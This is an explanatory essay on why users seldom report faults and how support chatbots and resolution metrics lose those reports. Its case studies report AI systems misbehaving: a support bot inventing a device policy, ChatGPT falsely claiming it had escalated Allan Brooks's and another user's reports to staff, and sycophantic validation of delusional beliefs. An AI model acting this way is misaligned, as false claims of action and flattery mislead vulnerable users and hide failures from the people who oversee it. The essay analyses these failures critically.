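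People also seem to complain more when they expect to succeed. Sellers settled 62% of clear-cut complaints to the customer's satisfaction, but only 50% of those that needed judgement and 36% of those about design. People who bought an expensive product on long-term credit complained about 59% of its problems, compared with 48% for those who paid cash. A buyer who still owes money can threaten not to pay, but her ongoing relationship with the seller may also make it easier to get in touch. Best and Andreasen could not separate the two explanations.

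People have some reason to doubt that complaining will help. In the 2020 Rage study, 58% of complainants felt they had got nothing. While 31% wanted an explanation of why the problem had occurred, which would have cost the company little, only 7% got one. Dissatisfied complainants were also 22 percentage points less loyal to the brand than people with a problem who had never complained. In the 1976 study they had been nine points more loyal, although the two studies did not define dissatisfaction in exactly the same way. These are correlations, and people with worse problems may be more likely both to complain and to leave. But they fit a pattern in which customers leave after complaining fails.

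Effort also deters people from complaining. In 2020, complainants contacted the company an average of 2.9 times about their most serious problem, and in 2025, 68% said complaining took effort, up from 65% in 2022.

Customers may be less likely to complain when they don't know whom to blame. Best and Andreasen expected more complaints about services than products, because it is obvious who performed a repair but not whether the shop or the factory ruined a toaster. The rates were 48% for services and 40% for products. Customers may also suspect that they caused the problem themselves, and sellers may encourage them to think so. When one household complained that clothes fell apart after a wearing or two, the shop replied that the children could have ripped them. Customers can also blame the product wrongly. Ross and Littlefield describe a man who complained about his dishwasher when the cause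 was an undersized water heater. His complaint was still useful because it brought a technician who could measure the water temperature.

People voiced 33% of their problems with medical and dental care and 29% of those with legal services, compared with 66% for appliance repairs. Best and Andreasen attributed the lower rates for professionals partly to deference. Another reason may be that a wrong diagnosis is harder to recognize than a failed fridge repair. Chatbots now answer many medical and legal questions, and a user who can't judge a doctor's advice will usually find it just as hard to judge a chatbot's.

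### How chatbot users react to bad answers

Estimates of how often chatbot users give feedback range from under 1% to nearly half because researchers count different things. The lowest figures are for ratings. Users of Google's internal coding assistant, for example, gave thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports at least one thumbs up or down in 19% of conversations with a research chatbot. People who try out a research chatbot may be more willing to help its developers than programmers in the middle of a task. Still, the research chatbot's users gave a thumbs down to only 2.2% of messages, mostly because the reply was nonsensical or off topic, which anyone can see without knowing the right answer.

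Users express more of their dissatisfaction in the conversation itself. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in just under 4%, much of it as vague as "wrong". *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. The 2024 study leaves out conversations in which the user wrote only once, and so could not have reacted to a reply, and it presumably defines feedback more loosely.

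*Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to classify the wording of programmers' messages to the coding assistant. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, more than ten times the share that received any rating, positive or negative. Conversations with negative wording averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so irritated users sent more messages. But users whose wording was more negative in the first few weeks were also slightly less likely to come back later, though the correlation was weak (0.15).

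In most of this feedback, the user is telling the model to correct its answer. Nobody at the company will see the message, and it can't lead to a repair, unless someone searches the conversations for such remarks.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Many rephrased the request or sent it again. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another company's model, or finished the work themselves. One participant said that explaining why an answer is wrong is hard, and another knew what they wanted but couldn't find wording that worked. People who blame their own phrasing are unlikely to report a fault. The five less experienced users were especially likely to give up, and several of them hadn't known that they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is, but they do show that a bad answer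 can lead users to retry, leave or say nothing.

### Fluent wrong answers

A wrong answer in confident, well-written prose is more like a design fault than a broken appliance, because nothing visibly fails and the user has to know something about the subject to suspect an error. If the pattern in the 1975 survey carries over to AI, users will often miss such errors and will report only a minority of those they notice. This is an inference from a survey about cars, clothes and groceries. To test it properly, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and count how many of those users noticed and reported.

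An AI error can become obvious once the user has something to compare it with. An invented reference looks plausible until the user searches for it, and a missing tax deduction is easy to see next to last year's return. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study estimated that a chatbot made up one or two of every five papers it cited. But checking takes time, and another participant did not check every line, relying instead on "more of a gut check".

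Studies of sycophancy suggest that users' approval is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different personalities by changing its system prompt. When a simulated user kept pushing back with wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time. The version without special instructions scored 60%, and the most sycophantic one scored 9%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the others. But the accuracy scores came from separate test questions, so we don't know how many wrong answers the participants saw, or whether they would have noticed them.

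A company that tracks only whether customers leave may also conclude that its system should flatter them more, even if this doesn't make its advice more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. Those who did so were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice.

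People who notice sycophancy do not always object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who resented its flattery and one who could no longer tell what was real. It also describes others who welcomed the validation and felt better for it.

The most worrying cases are users who act on a false belief and go on believing it. *Who's in Charge?* identified about 50 instances, a tiny fraction of the conversations studied, in which Claude users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that the model had validated. Many seemed to have acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude. In a similar number of cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through,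 and many regretted it immediately. Those who regretted it knew that something had gone wrong, but as far as the transcripts show, they told only Claude.

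## What can a support chatbot do to a report of a failure?

A user who tries to report a fault may not reach anyone who can fix it, because an automated support channel can lose her report in at least five ways. She may give up on the bot before it has identified the problem. The bot may give her a false reason why nothing is wrong, or tell her that it has alerted staff when it hasn't. The support desk may file her message under a category unrelated to faults. Or the bot may rely on the same model or documents as the product and repeat the product's mistake. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

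### Users who give up

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) describes bank customers who got stuck in loops of repetitive, unhelpful text, without reaching a person, when their problem was beyond the chatbot's abilities. The Bureau, a US agency that forwards consumers' complaints to banks, relied partly on complaints from bank customers, so the study shows that such loops exist but not how common they are. Many banks then used simple bots that followed fixed rules or looked for keywords, and today's language models cope better with problems described in unusual words.

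Other people avoid the bot from the start. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. Between 77% and 79% of those who had used a chatbot had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who had dealt with a live agent. But the chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, and the live agents 79% to 87%. (Fin's average resolution rate of 76% is not comparable, because it includes customers who simply stopped replying.)

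Even an unreliable bot can save customers time. Suppose reaching a person takes *w* minutes, and the bot takes *b* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*. If the bot fails, the customer joins the same queue. Trying the bot first then takes *b* + (1 − *p*) × *w* minutes on average, so it is faster when *b* is less than *p* × *w*. If the bot succeeds 38% of the time and the queue lasts ten minutes, trying the bot first saves time on average if it takes less than 3.8 minutes.

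Kagan and colleagues tested whether people choose this way. In their online experiments, participants repeatedly chose between two channels, and their choices affected how long they waited to earn a fixed payment. One channel had a queue but always succeeded. The other had no queue but failed with a known probability, and after a failure the participant had to queue for a second stage. People chose the second channel more often when it was faster or more reliable, but still considerably less often than if they had only wanted to save time.

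The researchers call this "gatekeeper aversion", and they found it even when they removed every hint that one channel was a bot. It combines a dislike of not knowing how long something will take with a dislike of having to go through several stages. Labeling the channels as human and bot made no detectable difference when waits were short, but further reduced use of the bot when waits were long. In a later experiment, research assistants played the live agents, and this added realism made people slightly more reluctant to use the bot. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the paper, concludes that companies that add a chatbot need to rethink the whole service process.

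These experiments measured which channel people chose, not whether they gave up. When the bot failed, a person took over and always solved the problem. Chatbot-only support has no second stage, so a failed attempt just wastes the user's time. Someone who wants to warn a company about a fault also has less to gain than someone who wants a refund. If people avoid a bot even when a person will help them after it fails, some will probably say nothing when the bot is the only option.

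A bad experience with a support chatbot can also discourage people from reporting later problems. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. If the chatbot mishandles a billing question from a user of the tax assistant in January, that user may not return in April to report a missing deduction. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, though, and some will use the chatbot again if they have no other way to reach the company.

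People who aren't customers may not find the support channel. In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not reported this to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published her complaint and several others, which it obtained through a freedom of information request. The FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not check the accounts.

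### An invented explanation

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and many programmers use it on more than one computer. In April 2025, one user found that logging in on one machine logged them out on the others. The user emailed Cursor's support address and soon got a reply signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure.

The programmer had no reason to think Sam wasn't a person, and described the reply on Reddit. Other users took the reply as confirmation that Cursor had changed its policy. Several users, including the programmer, said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and the programmer's workplace was also dropping the product.

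Within hours, Cursor said on Reddit that it had no such policy, and Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised on Hacker News. Sam, an AI system that wrote the first replies to support emails, had made up the rule. Truell attributed the logouts to a recent change meant to make sessions more secure, which had ended some by mistake. Cursor refunded the programmer and began to label AI-written support emails.

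The programmer had reported a specific, easily reproduced problem to the right address. But a language model can produce a fluent answer even when its search of the help articles finds nothing relevant, which is likely with a new bug. The rule sounded plausible because some software does limit each subscription to one device.

The invented rule also led users who believed it to stop seeing the logouts as a bug and start objecting to them as a business decision. If Cursor had asked departing customers why they were leaving, many would have named the device limit, and managers reading the answers would have thought about changing a policy that did not exist rather than checking the session code.

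The truth came out because the false explanation made people angry enough to post about it where Cursor's staff could see it. If Sam had blamed the programmer's internet connection, the programmer might have accepted that and not mentioned it again. The tax assistant's support bot could tell a user that the deduction no longer applies this year, and most people would have no reason to check. Cursor confirmed what had happened, so support bots can explain faults away, but it is hard to tell how often they do because the cases in which customers believe the bot leave hardly any trace.

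### False escalation claims

A chatbot can falsely claim that it has passed a report to staff. The best-documented cases come from ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter.

On 6 May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, the conversation grew into a supposed new branch of mathematics, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. ChatGPT told him that his theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages, and that he should warn the authorities. He contacted the US National Security Agency and others. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. On 24 May he described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT,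 which conceded after a long exchange that the discovery wasn't real.

Brooks then wanted OpenAI to know, so that it could protect other people. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including as a safety researcher, later read the full transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reprints long passages from it, describes the exchange. When Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that it "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". Brooks doubted this, and ChatGPT told him that his expressions of distress automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT answered that it had submitted several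 critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that it also told him, "Someone real is reviewing this".

ChatGPT could not start a human review. Its replies were so insistent that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. ChatGPT also can't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation, as Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, so it had no basis for telling Brooks about an automatic flag even if one existed.

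A language model can write "I have escalated this" without having sent a report. The claim is true only if the software around the model includes a function that sends reports and the model has called it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript for the New York Times, has described chatbots as "improv machines" that build on whatever story the conversation has established. When a distressed customer demands action, the reply that best fits the story is that help is on its way. Earlier, ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks that it could work on his project while he slept.

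Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces several of ChatGPT's assurances and alleges that OpenAI deliberately made the product addictive and sycophantic and cut its safety testing short. When Milton wrote about the case in March 2026, no court had ruled on these allegations and OpenAI had not filed a defence. The company told Milton that the situation was heartbreaking and that it would improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It had earlier pointed out to Nolan that Brooks had used an older version of ChatGPT. The evidence that the escalation claims were false comes from the transcript and OpenAI's answer to Adler, so it does not depend on the lawsuit.

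An older complaint from Pennsylvania, one of those Gizmodo published, is very similar. It came from a paying subscriber in their thirties with dangerously high blood pressure, who had spent many hours between 3 and 5 April 2025 writing with ChatGPT about illness and past trauma. When the user asked ChatGPT to compile and save the work, it allegedly replied that it had done so. It also allegedly wrote that it had escalated the matter to human support, that it was contacting the staff every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming. The user waited, and their blood pressure rose. ChatGPT later wrote that it had contacted nobody and saved nothing, and most of the files it produced were blank or incomplete.

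Nobody outside the FTC can check this account, and OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. But the user filed it months before the New York Times published Brooks's story, so that article could not have inspired it. ChatGPT reportedly explained that it had misled the user because it was programmed to put the brand before customers. This explanation is no better evidence about OpenAI than the promise of help was, because a model that invents an escalation can just as easily invent a motive for it.

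Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in April 2025. Three cases can't show how common such claims are, and all three involve ChatGPT itself, which users had turned to for support because nothing else answered them. A dedicated support agent can be connected to a ticket system, and its operator can check whether a ticket exists. Still, Cursor's support bot invented a policy, and such a bot could invent a ticket too.

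A false escalation claim is especially harmful because it gives people a reason to stop looking for another channel after they have already done the difficult work of noticing a failure, deciding to report it and describing it. Brooks was unusually suspicious and also contacted OpenAI's support. The Pennsylvania user apparently spent hours waiting for staff who did not know that anything was wrong.

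OpenAI had a record of Brooks's conversation. After a research project with MIT, the company had publicly released classifiers, which are programs that label messages by type. Adler ran some of them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They marked 83% of those messages as over-validating, 86% as showing unwavering agreement, and 91% as affirming that the user was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process.

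The New York Times reported, in a passage reprinted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The first warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded them to colleagues, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the company became aware of the behaviour. Many of the emails were not complaints, since they expressed amazement more than dissatisfaction. They reached people with authority because the senders had written to the chief executive, which few customers would think to do.

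### Reports filed under the wrong heading

Brooks's message to OpenAI's support desk clearly stated that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He wrote that it had severely affected him psychologically and that he feared other people might not get away in time. He described how ChatGPT had encouraged him to build weapons and contact government agencies, and he offered to send the transcripts.

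Brooks first received an automated screening message. After some back and forth, OpenAI sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored about him. Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He explained that he was reporting psychological harm, that this had nothing to do with personality settings, and that he wanted the Trust & Safety or legal team to see it. OpenAI replied with a general explanation of why chatbots sometimes make things up and advised him to click thumbs down on wrong or otherwise problematic answers.

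We can't see how OpenAI's system classified these messages, but the replies suggest that whoever or whatever sorted the first email probably matched its description of ChatGPT's behaviour towards Brooks to the closest prepared topic, personalisation. The second was probably matched to hallucination, the usual term for a chatbot's invented statements. Neither topic covered a report that the product had harmed someone. The suggested thumbs down would have made things worse by reducing three weeks of conversation to a click on a single answer.

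The accounts differ on who wrote these replies. According to the New York Times, the first ones seemed to come from an AI system, and the lawsuit alleges that Brooks had to send several emails to get past automated responses. But Adler describes the personalisation advice as OpenAI's personal reply, and Nolan attributes the failure to the company's human support teams. A later message, which appeared to come from a person, described the case as "a critical failure in the safeguards", but none of the published accounts mentions a resulting investigation.

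Both people and software failed Brooks. Managers at OpenAI had chosen how to staff the support desk and which topics its replies would cover. Someone there eventually understood what had gone wrong, but as far as we know, the only result was a sympathetic email. Adler said the "human safety nets" did not seem to have worked as intended. A human agent can misfile a report just as a bot can if both have to choose from the same list of topics.

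The CFPB found a similar problem at banks, where some chatbots recognised that a customer was disputing a transaction only if she used particular words. This is especially hard for people with limited English. A customer who writes "I never went to that shop" has clearly disputed the charge, but a program that searches for the word "dispute" will not recognise her message as a dispute.

Some users seem to expect their reports to be treated as feedback. A person in Virginia wrote to the FTC after ChatGPT had apparently convinced them that assassins were after them, and asked for the matter to go to OpenAI's Trust & Safety leaders as a formal report of harm, not as feedback. The writer evidently knew that a company would handle the two differently. Most customers don't know this and wouldn't know which term to use.

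The evidence for this mechanism is one well-documented correspondence and a regulator's description of older software. Nobody seems to have published a count. A company could produce one with little effort by having someone read a few hundred conversations labelled "refunds" or "account settings" and count the reports of faults.

### When the support bot shares the product's error

A support bot can also understand a report perfectly and reject it, because it has the same false information as the product.

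Suppose the February update gave the tax assistant an outdated table of deductions, and the company's help articles were based on the same table. A user writes that her deduction is missing. The support bot searches the articles and tells her that people in her situation don't qualify. A program that checks the answer against the company's documents will approve it. In the Cursor case the bot had no correct document to rely on, whereas this bot is wrong even though it accurately quotes a company document.

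A company that tests its support bot could easily miss errors the bot shares with the AI it supports. Suppose the support bot for an AI tax assistant gives the wrong answer to 5% of tax questions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, it will wrongly confirm the assistant's answer in about one of every 20 cases in which the assistant made an error. If both rely on the same outdated table, it may do so every time. The bot would score 95% on a general test in either case.

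The nearest thing to direct evidence about shared information again comes from the CFPB, which criticised bank chatbots that could only repeat the records a customer was disputing. If those records show a payment the customer never made, the chatbot will confirm it. This is a failure of shared data, though, and could happen with software that involves no AI.

The evidence is weaker still for shared models. Brooks's 50 or more reality checks are an extreme case, because he asked the same model about its own claims in the conversation that had produced them. Opening a new chat may not have helped much because, as Toner pointed out, ChatGPT could by then draw on a user's earlier chats.

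The New York Times tested whether other companies' models would have done better. Its reporters gave parts of Brooks's conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, affirming his supposed breakthrough. Yet Gemini had rejected the same theory when Brooks described it in a new chat. His wording also seems to have mattered. Milton reports that about a week before that chat, Brooks had asked Gemini more leading questions about the theory, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory was viable.

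In this small test, the conversation a model was shown mattered more than which company had made it. A support bot that is given only the user's complaint might therefore catch an error even if it runs on the same model as the product, while a bot from another developer might repeat the error if it is first given the whole conversation. But journalists tried only a few prompts on models from 2025, and none of the models was working as a support agent.

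A support bot that runs on the same model as the product it supports could repeat the product's mistakes. No published case seems to show this happening, though sharing a model is probably common. OpenAI's phone agent, for example, answers questions about ChatGPT and presumably runs on a closely related model. A customer who got the same wrong answer from both would have little reason to suspect it, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

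### Filtering and destruction

If the channel only filters a report, a usable record still exists and the company can recover it later, but the company cannot recover a report that the channel has destroyed.

| What happens | What the company still has | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives up on the bot | Nothing, or the first lines of a conversation | Destruction |
| The bot falsely claims to have alerted staff | A chat that nobody has a reason to open | Destruction, unless someone searches the chats |
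| The bot invents an explanation | The user's message, marked as answered | Filtering |
| The support desk files the report under the wrong heading | The full message with a misleading label | Filtering |
| The bot shares the product's error | The user's message and a confident wrong answer | Filtering |

False claims of escalation are the hardest to classify. Brooks could still export more than 3,000 pages of his chat, but ChatGPT had sent nothing to OpenAI's support desk, and the company had hundreds of millions of other users. Such a chat is a usable record only if the company already searches its chats for that kind of harm. If the user deletes it in disgust, the company may lose even the chance of finding it.

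When a chatbot invents an explanation for a failure, staff can miss the report it answered, and other users may never send theirs. Cursor still had the programmer's email, so its staff could reread it once they knew about the bug. But users who read about the invented device limit on Reddit and believed it had no reason to write in about the logouts.

Reports filed under the wrong heading are the easiest to recover. In the tax example, 20 users wrote in and the chatbot filed five of their messages as possible faults. An analyst could find the other 15 in an afternoon by reading through the "refunds" folder. Rereading helps less when the chatbot and the product share an error. An analyst who checks the conversations against the same outdated table will repeat the error, so she would have to look up the tax rules herself.

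## Why do support systems count silence as success?

When a customer gives up on a support chatbot, the company's support statistics usually improve. Companies judge automated support mainly by how many conversations end without involving an employee, and that number includes the conversations customers abandon.

### What the common measures record

Besides deflection and assumed resolutions, companies also measure confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says the answer helped. A satisfaction score, often called CSAT, is the average rating customers give in a short survey after the conversation. The repeat contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, such as a week.

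Suppose the user with the missing tax deduction reads the bot's explanation of why refunds vary, doesn't believe it, closes the chat, and never returns.

| Measure | What it records about her |
|---|---|
| Deflection | A success, since no employee took part |
| Confirmed resolution | Nothing |
| Assumed resolution | A success, since she stopped replying |
| Satisfaction score | Nothing, unless she fills in the survey |
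| Repeat contact | A success, since she never comes back |

Only the survey could show that she left without help, and she would have to fill it in for a company that has just wasted her time. The survey may also miss customers who object openly. Sher writes in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat*, a help page for the support agent Fin, that companies can send the survey when a customer replies positively or falls silent after an answer. A customer who replies that the answer is wrong meets neither condition.

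A confirmed resolution is better evidence than silence, but customers can confirm a wrong answer. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026), a business customer's request to Fin's developers, points out that someone may think an answer is perfect and later discover that it wasn't. Fin accepts "Ok thanks" as confirmation, so if a bot falsely claimed to have alerted the engineers and the customer thanked it, the conversation would presumably count as a confirmed resolution.

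### How Fin counts and charges

Companies that use Fin pay $0.99 per "outcome", which is usually a resolution. Under Fin's published rules, an assumed resolution, recorded after 24 hours of silence, costs the same as a confirmed one. The agent must have given an actual answer first, so a reply to a greeting doesn't count. If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, the matter stays open.

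The company pays at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks. In chat, Fin can send a follow-up message after four minutes of silence, and the company can use that message to offer to connect the customer with a person.

Fin's billing rules explicitly count a customer who leaves frustrated with an answer as an assumed resolution, and the company using Fin pays for it. If Fin detects the frustration first and hands the customer to an employee, there is no charge. Fin's maker therefore advises companies to set up rules that hand over frustrated customers, but a customer who decides the bot is useless without saying so may give it nothing to detect.

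According to Sher's pricing page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation still counts as resolved when an employee joins it, provided Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. The page also describes an optional setting under which Fin responds to a request for a person by first asking for more details. If the customer then goes silent, the conversation counts as resolved and the company pays. Sher's set-up page contradicts this, stating that the conversation goes to the support team and doesn't count as resolved. If the pricing page is right, a customer who asked for a person and never got one can appear in the statistics as a success.

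Even Fin's maker has been confused about these rules. At an event in May 2025, the company, then called Intercom, announced that businesses would no longer pay for a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. When a customer welcomed the change on the company's forum (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*), Intercom replied that the announcement had been a mistake.

There is a correction for customers who return. If someone comes back to the same conversation for more help, Fin's maker deducts the resolution, even if it fell in an earlier billing period. But evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, noted that a customer who sends an email three days later, phones, or starts a fresh chat has opened a new conversation. The published rule doesn't cover her, so the first conversation stays resolved. (The writer was thinking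 of building an auditing product and so had an interest in finding a problem.)

In May 2026, Osmundsen asked for a report showing customers who open a new conversation soon after a resolution, and Intercom marked the request as "Released" in June. Such a report can include only conversations that pass through Intercom's software. To find a phone call or an email in another system, a business has to export both sets of records, match them by customer, and read a sample to see whether the second contact was about the same problem.

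Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that charging per resolution aligns Intercom's interests with those of its customers, because it earns money only when Fin, its support bot, performs well. This is better than charging per message, which would reward Intercom for sending more messages. But Intercom charges for recorded resolutions, and when the person seeking help stops replying, recording a resolution means guessing that the problem was solved.

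In March 2026 the company partly addressed the incentive to avoid handoffs. It now also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a Procedure (a series of steps the business has written) that ends by handing the customer to a person. If a business wrote a Procedure for reports of product faults, the company would lose no revenue by passing them on. But the company still earns nothing when a customer simply asks for a human, and a Procedure handoff doesn't raise the resolution rate that managers watch.

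### Did the silent customers get their answer?

Many customers who stop replying have surely had their problem solved. Someone who asks how to change a password may read the steps, change it and never write back. If companies counted only confirmed resolutions, they would record her case as a failure and undercount the cases they solved.

Two businesses that checked Fin's resolutions in their own records reached very different conclusions. A user who replied to evidueMaker had audited them several times at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In nearly all of these, Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked. bosbeest reviewed 40 tickets involving Fin and judged that it had not solved nine of the 16 marked as resolved. That would lower the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the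 post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). Sixteen tickets is a very small sample, and the two businesses may have configured Fin differently.

Neither audit seems to have asked the customers. Someone reading a transcript can tell that a customer is still struggling only if the customer wrote something that shows it or came back. The reader also can't distinguish a customer who "did not like the correct answer" from one reporting a fault that the help articles don't mention yet.

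Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a small language model that sorts customers' replies into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. Intercom trained it on 900,000 exchanges, and it missed about 9% of the replies that the larger model then in use had labelled negative. Intercom acknowledged that mistaking a bad experience for a good one would abandon the user and charge the business unfairly, and it values confirmed resolutions more than assumed ones. But the model can only classify replies, and when a customer leaves without writing one, Intercom assumes a resolution.

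No published study seems to have asked silent customers whether their problem was solved. The closest evidence is the survey by Kagan and colleagues, but it covered many companies' bots and relied on people's memory.

Silence is much weaker evidence of success when a customer reports a new fault than when they ask a routine question. The help articles explain how to reset a password, so a customer who goes silent after asking about that probably got the right answer. No article covers a new fault, so the customer may have gone silent after a plausible but irrelevant answer. A company that counts silence as success could be right about 95% of its silent customers overall and still be wrong about nearly all of those who had found a fault.

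### A rising resolution rate with fewer recorded faults

Suppose the maker of the tax assistant has 100 support conversations in March and 100 in April. Each month, 20 are about a product fault and 80 are ordinary questions. At the end of March, the company improves its help articles and makes the bot slower to hand customers over to employees. Employees record half the faults that reach them, and the bot records none. These figures are made up.

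| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the answer helped | 20 | 20 |
| Customer stops replying after an answer | 40 | 58 |
| Employee takes over | 40 | 22 |
| Resolution rate | 60% | 78% |
| Conversations about a fault that reach an employee | 12 | 4 |
| Faults that employees record | 6 | 2 |

The resolution rate rises by 18 points. Ten of these come from ordinary questions that the bot can now answer, which is an improvement. The other eight come from customers who found a fault and left without reaching anyone. The rate counts both groups as resolved, and recorded faults fall by two-thirds although the product is no better.

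The 18 additional resolutions also appear to save the company money. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* puts the cost of a conversation with a human agent at $6 to $12. At Fin's prices, the resolutions would cost the company $17.82 and save it at least $108 in staff time. The same page warns that customers whom a bot turns away without solving their problem are a hidden cost because they tend to come back, but that cost does not include customers who never return.

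A resolution rate can also rise because the company changes which conversations it counts. Intercom gave Fin's average as 67% in March 2026, and Fin's *Resolution Rate* now gives 76%. According to Wonderchat, a competitor, Intercom stopped counting conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer in its June reporting change, which raised the rate without changing the number of resolutions. The change may be reasonable, but part of the increase since March may not reflect better answers.

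OpenAI's figures for its own telephone line raise the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a 75% resolution rate and a 15-point cut in handoffs, which means that about 150 fewer of every 1,000 calls reached a person. The agent may have learned to answer those callers' questions, but it may also have become better at keeping them away from staff, or different people may have been calling.

Other figures could distinguish between these explanations. If the answers had improved, fewer callers would contact OpenAI again by phone, chat or email, and reviewers sampling the calls that no longer reached staff would find the answers correct. Product faults recorded per 1,000 calls would stay about the same unless the product had changed. If the agent had been suppressing reports, more callers would hang up midway or try another channel, and recorded faults would fall.

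OpenAI's announcement contains no figures for repeat contacts, abandoned calls or fault reports. OpenAI says that within weeks the agent met or exceeded its benchmarks for grading human support staff. That is some evidence of better answers, but OpenAI published neither the benchmarks nor the scores.

### When does it pay to make complaining difficult?

Companies can lose reports this way without meaning to, but some may also have a financial reason not to mind. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) developed a mathematical model of a two-level support department. First-level agents can offer only limited compensation. To get more, a customer has to take her claim to a manager, which takes time and is annoying. Claims differ in severity, and some are illegitimate.

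In this model, a customer goes on to the manager only if the extra money is worth the extra trouble. Suppose 100 customers each have a fair claim to $60. The first agent can offer $10 and a manager would pay in full, so a customer gains $50 by persisting. If 60 of the customers decide that $50 isn't worth the trouble, the company pays those 60 a total of $600 and the other 40 a total of $2,400. It saves $3,000 of the $6,000 it owed.

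Dukes and Zhu's main result is that such a structure can increase a firm's profits by screening out both less severe and illegitimate claims. Stopping false claims is a legitimate aim. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), which describes an early version of the model, assumes that the firm honours legitimate complaints and minimises its payouts within that limit. Even so, a customer with a small but valid claim may decide it isn't worth pursuing.

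*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) draws on interviews with call centre managers and a look at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. At an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products, first-level agents could not give refunds. They told customers who insisted to phone the US headquarters during business hours. According to the article, women, African Americans and Latinos may also find dealing with customer service more burdensome. If so, they would get smaller payouts on average, and the bias in who complains would increase.

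This evidence shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how much companies earn from it. The Star Tribune's *Your call is important to us* reports that the two researchers did not measure customer service across industries. They also wrote about human call centres. But a chatbot that can't pay refunds or file reports resembles the first level of those call centres, and a user who has lost $60 to a software fault has the kind of claim that level screens out.

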